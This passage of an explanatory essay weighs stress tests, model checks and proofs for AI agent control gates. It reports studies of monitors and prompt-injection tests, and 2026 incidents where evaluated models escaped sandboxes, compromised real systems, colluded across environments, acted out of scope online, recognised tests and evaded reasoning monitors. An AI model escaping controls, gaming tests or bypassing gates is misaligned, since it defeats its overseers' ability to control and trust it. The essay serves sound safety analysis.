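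A proof can succeed and still miss an error in the code. The spending-cap proof uses integers with no maximum. If the code stores cents in a signed 32-bit number, a total above about 21.5 million euros can wrap around to a negative value. That value is below the cap, so the gate would allow the order.

### The release-gate study

Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates* combines an exhaustive check with several attempts to keep the model close to the code. In its agent runtime, a control layer gives a verdict on each proposed action. If the verdict is "allow", the layer issues a single-use token for that action, and the tools reject any action without a matching token.

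The formal model includes the verdicts, the tokens, the component that executes actions and the supervisor's stop orders. A program explored all 291 of its reachable states and found that three invariants held in every one:

- No action executes without a valid, matching token issued in the same tick of the runtime's clock.
- After a pause or kill takes effect, the agent performs no action in any later tick.
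- No token works twice.

A faulty checker that always reported success would have given the same result. Soni therefore made three broken versions of the model, each allowing one kind of violation. The checker found all three violations and returned the shortest path to each: four steps for an action that bypassed the control layer, eight for an action after a stop order and five for a reused token. These checks are part of the regular test suite, which would fail if the checker stopped finding the violations.

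Running the checker on broken models is the same idea as seeding defects in a gate, and it is good evidence that the checker works for these three kinds of fault. Exhaustive search is well suited to the eight-step case because random tests rarely produce one particular sequence of that length. But the broken models do not show whether the actual software contains a fault that the model leaves out.

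Soni replays execution traces through the model and fails the software build if the model rejects one. The model accepted one million synthetic traces of legal behaviour and rejected one hand-written trace in which an action bypassed the control layer.

The million accepted traces contain only permitted behaviour, so they test whether the model is too strict. A model that accepted everything would also pass. The traces contain no exposures, so they don't test the gate's ability to block, though they are easy to misread as a million blocked attacks. By the rule of three, they would at best show that the model wrongly rejects fewer than about three in a million legal traces of this kind.

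Synthetic traces are also weaker evidence than recorded ones, because they may come from the same rules as the model. Traces recorded from the running software can reveal where it differs from the model, provided the log is complete. If a payment bypasses both the gate and the log, the remaining trace may show no violation.

The single rejected trace, made by hand, checks only that the replay program rejects at least one trace that records a bypass. A correct program must reject every such trace, because the exhaustive search had already shown that the model contains no path to a bypass.

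The study also includes a conventional test of the running system. A language model with 7 billion parameters drafted actions in response to 432 attempts to plant instructions, and none caused a real action. If the attempts were independent draws from some population, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.69%. This test used a real language model but only a fixed set of attacks, whereas the exhaustive check covered every sequence in the formal model without including a language model.

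Soni added capabilities in six further releases and reports that the original invariants held throughout, "without a single change". Part of this result is weaker than it sounds, because rechecking an unchanged 291-state model must give the same answer, whatever happened to the rest of the software. The growth of the test suite from 122 to 563 tests is more relevant, because tests that run the code can detect a change in it. The summary table also lists the 291-state check for all six original invariants, although the description of the check covers only three.

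Soni acknowledges the main limits. The check is exhaustive only within a small model that omits the learned function for scoring each action's risk. If that function gives a dangerous action a low score, the control layer may issue a valid token for it without violating any of the three invariants. Soni's runtime monitors check only a sample of live events, so they only partly close the gap between the model and the code. All the numbers come from the project's own test suite. Soni planned an outside challenge and a deployment lasting several months, but neither was complete when the paper appeared.

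### What a state count can tell a reader

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) reports a similar check of an architecture for enforcing policies on agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. TLC generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, to a search depth of 8 and found no violations. If TLC continued until it found no new states, as it normally does, then every state the model can reach is reachable within about eight steps, and longer runs only revisit those states. If the search instead stopped at that depth, the result does not cover longer runs.

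The number of states depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The purchasing gate, for example, has two states in one model and seven in another. Having 324 states rather than Soni's 291 therefore does not make this result stronger. It matters more which parts of the system the model represents.

Sharma's design turns the policy into a grammar, a set of rules for which text the language model can generate, so the model cannot write a forbidden action. But Sharma acknowledges that a grammar controls only the form of an action. The system will execute a harmful action that has a permitted form and record it as compliant. The grammar also cannot enforce a rule that it omits, and checking more states would not solve either problem.

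Running a check on deliberately broken models shows more about it than its state count does. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a model with 340 states and 419 transitions, and 13 variants with one defect each. The defects include ignoring the order of actions, relying on outdated authorisation and letting an action bypass the gate. The checker found a violation in every variant and none in the complete model. These variants cover more kinds of fault than Soni's three broken versions, but the researchers treat the counts as regression checks, not as evidence about unbounded programs or unrestricted natural language.

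### Proofs that depend on how the system is deployed

Some papers prove theorems about agent systems without listing the systems' states. Even a correct theorem can offer little protection if the deployment doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, make these assumptions unusually explicit. Their system records each run as a signed log of events, the data needed to replay the run, and a contract stating what the agent may do. A validator then checks the record against five conditions, one of which is that every action with an effect refers to an earlier decision by the gate to allow it. If all five hold, the system issues a certificate.

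The certificate covers only one run, but the theorem covers every record an attacker might produce. It bounds the chance that a record passes validation although the system actually violated one of its guarantees. If the cryptography is secure, this chance is at most a negligible amount plus

ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first term is the probability that an action with a lasting effect is missing from the log, the second that an undeclared input influenced a step, and the third that the log's clock runs out of order. These probabilities depend on how well an organisation manages its credentials, software and clocks, so they cannot be derived mathematically.

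For a purchasing agent, the first term is probably the most important. If someone pays a supplier with a leaked bank password, the log contains no record of the payment, and the validator has nothing to reject. Rhodes and Kang prove that the log is complete if only one component holds the necessary credentials and that component must receive confirmation from the log before it acts. The result is useful because an organisation can check who holds its credentials more easily than it can search for missing events.

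An organisation would again need sampling to measure ε_tc. To show with 95% confidence that ε_tc is below 0.001, it would have to take about 3,000 independently chosen payments from its bank statements and find every one in the log. The sample must come from the bank statements because a payment missing from the log can't appear in a sample of the log. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gate's signing key or the component that writes the log, so the three terms don't include those failures.

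Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, also tested a prototype with 10,000 bypass attempts and 10,000 altered logs, and the validator rejected them all. Their design guarantees that such records fail, so they correctly describe this as confirmation that the mechanism works, not as a security result. They also point out that an agent can take a harmful action and still receive a valid certificate if the contract permits that action.

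Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove a limit on the number of unauthorised irreversible actions by an agent that runs unattended for many iterations. The two halves of their theorem depend on different assumptions.

The first half concerns actions that fixed rules can recognise as unauthorised from the record, such as an action without a valid token. The system counts these and halts when the count reaches a budget B. It checks the count after each task, and at most m irreversible actions can happen between checks. The count was therefore at most B − 1 at the last check that let the agent continue, and at most m more actions can follow. The total can never exceed

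B + m − 1.

With a budget of 3 and at most 2 actions between checks, the agent can take at most 4 irreversible actions, however long it runs. No language model takes part in the count, so this limit holds even if the model reviewing the agent's work colludes with it. The limit does require that every irreversible action pass through the gate and that nobody can reset the counter.

The second half concerns unauthorised actions that the fixed rules accept, for example a payment that has all the right permissions but that the operator never intended. Only a separate arbiter, which combines rules with a language-model check, can detect these. The theorem assumes that it flags each iteration containing such an action with a probability of at least δ, and that the system then halts. The expected number of these iterations is therefore at most 1/δ, and with at most m actions in each, the expected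 number of actions is at most

m/δ.

If m is 2, this gives 4 actions when δ is 0.5, 20 when it is 0.1 and 200 when it is 0.01. These are averages, so an individual deployment could have more.

The assumption about δ is hard to establish because it must hold in every situation an attacker can create. Suppose the arbiter catches 90% of attacks in a test but always misses one kind. Then δ is zero for that kind, and the second half of the theorem gives no limit. A stress test can estimate the average detection rate for the attacks it contains, but not the minimum over all possible attacks.

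The experiments give the design more limited support. In 1,000 attack episodes of five types, the attack success rate was 0.1% with the full system and between 88.4% and 97.6% with the alternatives. Wu and colleagues aimed each type of attack at a particular component, so the comparison shows what the components contribute against those attacks but doesn't measure the worst-case value of δ.

The theorem is useful for limiting damage, but neither half of it can establish the invariant that no payment executes without an approval. The first limit is one action even with the smallest possible budget, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound "constrains an expectation rather than an absence".

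### Checking a model learned from samples

A developer can write a model of a gate from its rules, but nobody has comparable rules for a language model's choices. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a model from the agent's recorded runs. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, then counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another. In one example, 31 of 184 transitions from a state with the stove off led to a state with it on, an estimated probability of 16.85%.

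The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the chain will ever enter an unsafe state. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its current state and intervenes if the predicted probability of remaining safe is too low.

The calculation is exact for the learned chain, but the chain is uncertain because it is estimated from a sample of runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs for each household task, which they acknowledge is too few for a formal guarantee. They calculate that guaranteeing a predicted probability within 0.1 of the true one, at 95% confidence, requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 would be far too large for a rule that the agent should never break, because the true probability of a violation could be 11%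 when the predicted one is 1%.

Unseen transitions are a particular problem. Suppose a developer learns a chain from 10,000 clean runs of the purchasing agent, whose gate has defect B, and records only whether an approval is in force. Observed frequencies give an estimated probability of zero for an unapproved payment. ProbGuard usually adds one imaginary observation to every transition that makes sense. If an unapproved payment counts as such a transition, the estimate becomes about 0.01% per run, as if one of the 10,000 runs had contained a violation. The true figure is 0.0015%. Both estimates would be practically the same for a gate without the defect, so neither helps determine whether the defect exists.

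More runs would not solve the whole problem, because Defect B depends on the last six events and a chain that records only the approval omits them. Wang and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not cover errors caused by recording the wrong facts. Statistical model checking avoids this particular source of error because it counts violations in complete runs, without first reducing them to a chain.

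ProbGuard is more convincing as a warning system. Without it, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at the strictest setting, the agent behaved unsafely in only 2.6% of cases but completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of cases and completed 47.7% of its tasks. These figures measure the complete system, so they don't depend on the chain being accurate.

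In seven driving scenarios, the monitor predicted every violation. But at the only tested threshold without false alarms, two warnings came less than half a second ahead, one of them just 0.01 seconds before the violation.

### What happens to software after verification

A correct proof can still establish the wrong rule. If the formal rule ignores revocations, as Kaptein and colleagues' sample policy does, a model checker or a proof will show that a gate satisfies the rule even if the gate ignores them too.

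This kind of mistake is probably common when language models write the formal rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They gave their lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, so these percentages may not apply to other tasks.

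Showing that the code matches a verified model is a separate task, for which developers often resort to testing. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) compared a gate's deployed code with its verified model over 12 million operations and found no differences, but describes this as evidence of a match, not proof.

Two studies of conventional software give a better idea of how much verification achieves in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program gave different outputs, at least one compiler had translated it wrongly. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

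One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in parts that the proof did not cover, but it found no wrong-code errors in the verified part in about six years of processor time. That second result is limited to the kinds of program Csmith generates, although Csmith was able to detect wrong-code errors, since it found them in the other compilers.

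Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced wrong results. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols. Most of the bugs were in the code that connected the verified parts to the operating system and the network, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

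These studies suggest that proofs remove errors very effectively from the parts they cover, and that testers should then concentrate on the unverified code around those parts. For a purchasing agent with a verified gate, this would include the code that reads approvals from a database, converts a model's output into a payment request and sends it to the bank. The evidence may not transfer perfectly, because compilers and network protocols have much more precise specifications than many organisational policies.

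The three methods therefore examine different objects, and a violation means something different in each.

| | Stress test | Bounded model check | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | A sample of runs of the software or a simulation | Every reachable state of a finite model | All states of a model or program covered by the theorem |
| Claim that success supports | The violation probability is below a stated bound, at a stated confidence, for the test distribution | The invariant holds in every run of the finite model | The invariant holds in every run that satisfies the assumptions, with no limit on size unless the theorem sets one |
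| Main assumptions | The runs are independent and the checker detects violations | The model matches the software and the bounds leave out nothing important | The formal rule is the intended one, the deployment satisfies the assumptions and the proof is correct |
| Meaning of a failure | The tested system broke the rule, unless the test set-up or checker was wrong | The model breaks the rule, and a replay can show whether the software does too | The rule may be false, or the proof may need a stronger invariant |

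## When conditions differ from the test

More runs lower the bound on the violation probability, but the bound applies only to runs from the test distribution. An agent can break a rule far more often under other conditions, even if the test runs were independent and the checker made no mistakes. A proof may also no longer apply, depending on what has changed.

### Routes that the simulator lacks

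In a simulator, the purchasing agent may be able to pay a supplier only through the gate. On the company's network, it might also find a saved password for the bank's website and use it to bypass the gate. If the simulator doesn't include that route, this violation can't occur in any test run, however many runs the developer adds.

An agent that can write code may also build its own way around a gate. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents towards paths nobody anticipated, so adding a gate may make an agent look for a way around it.

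A proof about the simulated system has the same weakness. It covers every path in the model, but the model omits the bank's website, much as it omits a coding error when the code differs from the model.

Several evaluations in 2026 were less isolated than their developers assumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the same incident for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents were in unsanctioned contact across separate test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world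 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had believed were cut off from the internet.

Both companies ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than their public products have, so the incidents do not show how often deployed agents do such things. But a single case refutes the assumption that a test environment has no way out. The formula for clean runs also requires the runs to be independent, and those of OpenAI's agents were not, because the agents were in contact with each other.

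Anthropic found its three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often failures occur, because four of the six runs used the same scenario and the risk depended on how each environment was set up. More runs in a properly isolated environment would have lowered the rate without making the faulty environments any safer.

### Ten runs out of 122

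The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. This figure comes from seven models attempting hacking exercises on two simulated networks, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It depends heavily on the mix of models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. For Mythos 5 alone the rate is 21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%. At that rate, 122 runs would have produced about 26 cases instead of ten.

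Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI also found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, although others acted out of scope with correct instructions. AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 8.2% is therefore almost no guide to how often a purchasing agent would break a rule, but it does show the behaviour was not a one-in-a-million event under those conditions.

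### A situation that is rare only in the test

Real tasks can also arrive in different proportions. Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes has to pay a supplier that has just changed its bank details. This happens in 0.1% of test runs, and the agent breaks a rule in 1% of them. It never breaks the rule in other runs. If each situation s makes up a share wₛ of the runs and has a violation rate vₛ, the overall violation probability is

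Σ wₛ × vₛ.

Suppose a situation comes up in 0.1% of test runs and leads to a violation in 1% of those cases. The violation probability per test run is then 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%. If a bank later closes and the situation comes up in 10% of real runs, the probability rises to 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. A million runs would then contain about 1,000 violations instead of 10, even though the agent and the gate haven't changed.

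A suite of 10,000 test runs would include the situation only about ten times, and would find no violations about 90% of the time. The upper bound calculated from a suite with no violations, 0.03%, would be correct for the test distribution but less than a third of the real rate.

A developer who knows how often each situation occurs in real use can correct for the difference by calculating a separate bound for each one. Ten runs with changed bank details and no violations are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26% in that situation. If the situation makes up 10% of real runs, it could contribute up to 2.6% to the real rate. Testing it 3,000 times without a violation would lower this contribution to 0.01%. As with importance sampling, the correction fails if the test never includes a situation, because there are no runs to reweight.

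The real proportions also change over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often several of OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation.

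A proof that an invariant holds in every run remains valid when event frequencies change, because it makes no use of probabilities. The two-state model of the purchasing gate is equally correct whether payments make up 1% or 90% of events. A calculated probability does depend on event frequencies, even when a model checker derives it exactly from a chain of learned frequencies.

### Changes after the test

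A developer may add a tool or edit the policy after the test, and a provider may update the language model without telling anyone. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that an agent's behaviour can drift in this way while its code and permissions stay the same. They also claim that an agent without adaptive controls will cross some limit within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. That timescale is better read as a conjecture, because their paper is conceptual and they base the figure on another researcher's simulation and a set of eleven case studies.

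Changing models can have a large effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%. A developer switching from Astra to Sol would have seen the rate rise, so one model's clean record cannot be assumed to carry over to another.

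A proof about a gate still applies after the language model is replaced, provided it covers every action that any model could propose, but it may no longer apply once the gate itself changes. If an update caused errors like the deliberate ones in Besanson's simulation, so that the gate misjudged one large order in ten, the old proof would hold only for the previous version of the gate.

### Actions chosen because they succeed

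Defect B lets an unapproved payment through in 0.0015% of random runs. A dishonest supplier who learned the six-event sequence and was able to trigger those events could cause a violation every time. Reweighting ordinary tasks would not predict this, because the supplier chooses the sequence because the gate fails on it.

An agent can have the same effect without intending any harm. Suppose there are 200 ways to retry a refused payment, and one gets past the gate. A scripted agent that tries one at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. An agent that tries 100 different ones has a 50% chance, and one that tries all 200 is certain to succeed. If the successful agent leaves a note explaining how, other agents need only one attempt each. AISI attributes the actions in its tests partly to this kind of persistence, since the agents kept looking for a way through a difficult task.

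A proof has an advantage over a stress test here because it covers every sequence of modelled events, including one that an opponent has chosen after months of study. The opponent's best option is then to look for something the model leaves out, such as a leaked password, so the proof's assumptions need at least as much testing as the gate.

### Agents that recognise tests

The bound from a stress test also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use. To check whether a model could tell the two apart, Williams and colleagues gave complete runs by GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each run was a test or real use. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of runs from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In their reasoning, the copies mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

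A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during a task. In 26.8% of runs of tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and in none of the coding and mathematics tests. Such reasoning was also more likely to influence the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated use, according to the researchers' automated judgements.

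The problem may be growing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment, given how often the model recognised its tests. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists this awareness as a limitation of its results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, however, describes "concerning hints" of the same tendency but only modest apparent effects on behaviour.

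Even a modest effect of test recognition on behaviour can matter when violations are rare. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it believes it is in a test, and breaks it in 0.1% of other runs. If it recognises 99% of test runs, the violation probability in the test is 0.001%, and a suite of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no violations. If it mistakes 5% of real runs for tests, the real violation probability is 0.095%. The 99% and 5% figures are close to those that Williams and colleagues measured, but the violation rates of 0% and 0.1% are invented. If the agent recognises every test run, the suite will not reveal the problem however many runs it includes.

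The bias can also go the other way, because an agent can be more reckless when it believes nothing is real. In Anthropic's incidents, some models treated real systems as part of an exercise.

An agent that recognises a test may make fewer forbidden attempts, so a stress test of a gate made of ordinary code may exercise the gate less often. A proof about the same gate is unaffected, because the gate's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

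### Rehearsing with real tasks

Drawing test tasks from real use addresses both the unrealistic mix of tasks and models' ability to recognise tests. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the old model's last response, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses as a forecast, and compared it with the rate after release. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

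OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed substantially. In 13 such cases where the researchers could make the comparison, the forecasts correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 12, while predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in seven. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

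The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers expected the model to use its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a web search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but found that it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and calculate that a perfect simulation would have kept every forecast within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate. The details missing from the simulation therefore mattered more than the change in conversations.

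OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also cannot show what users will ask for once an agent has new tools.

When testing agents, the tester has to prevent the proposed actions from taking effect. OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks by employees. A separate model was then asked to pick out the real run. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had the original run, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to other services. When the simulator had none of these, the separate model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

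A company could do something similar by running the purchasing agent alongside its staff. The agent would receive each real order and propose payments, and the gate would record its decisions, but nobody would send the agent's payments to the bank. The mix of tasks would be real and the count of exposures realistic. The trial couldn't show how the agent would respond to events that only a real payment would cause, such as a supplier's reply to a mistaken one, and even a convincing imitation of the bank may omit the fault that matters. The trial is also harmless only if the agent stays separated from the bank, and the incidents of 2026 show that a developer has to check this.

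### Release in stages

A staged release lets some actions take effect but limits how many. Suppose the real violation rate is 0.1% and the company expects 100,000 runs a month. Releasing the agent everywhere would cause about 100 violations in the first month. If the company starts with 1,000 runs, it can expect about one violation and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If it sees none and moves on to 10,000 runs, it can expect about ten violations and is almost certain to see at least one.

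These runs involve real systems, users and consequences, so they can reveal routes and situations that no simulator contains. They represent the next stage only if little changes in between. Early users may be unusually careful or have different permissions. For example, OpenAI notes that some of its cybersecurity results for Astra reflect a special form of access rather than the default production settings.

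Staging reveals a violation only after it has happened. This is acceptable if the company can reverse a payment, or if a limit of 100 euros per order keeps the loss tolerable. But it doesn't protect the first person whose medical record an agent sends to the wrong address. If even one violation would be unacceptable, the company needs a reason to trust the gate before the first stage begins.

### Checking in operation and after changes

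After release, the company can keep running the same checker on the agent's actual records. These records come from the conditions the agent really works in, and even a small set, such as Yin's 108 cryptocurrency transactions, can expose failures that a simulator would miss. With enough clean runs, the company can also calculate a bound on the failure rate for the period it observed, but not for later periods.

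OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring every run in which an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools. It also reports that Astra, when instructed to, can sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning. An invariant about payments is easier to monitor because the checker can compare bank records with approvals and ignore the agent's explanations.

The value of this monitoring depends on how quickly someone acts on it. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only when reviewing its records in late July. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. At one violation a day, a nightly check limits the damage to about one violation, while a review after three months finds about 90. Only a control that acts beforehand can prevent an irreversible action, and that control needs testing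 like any other gate.

Marín and Chaudhary propose watching for drift before a violation occurs. Their system compares the recent frequency pᵢ of each kind of event with its earlier frequency qᵢ, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This measure is zero when nothing has changed, but it responds mostly to changes in how often common events occur. If payments rise harmlessly from 10% to 15% of an agent's actions, it reaches 0.012. If unapproved payments rise a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, it reaches only 0.0036. A drift monitor can therefore give early warning of a broad change in behaviour, but the company still has to check the invariant itself.

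After a known change to the model, tools or policy, a company should test the new version before it acts on anything real. OpenAI tests Astra against attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks. Neither kind of test helps with an update that the provider didn't announce, so a company should keep the model version fixed where it can and repeat a smaller test on a schedule where it can't. If a retest finds a fault after the agent has made an irreversible payment, it can protect only later payments.
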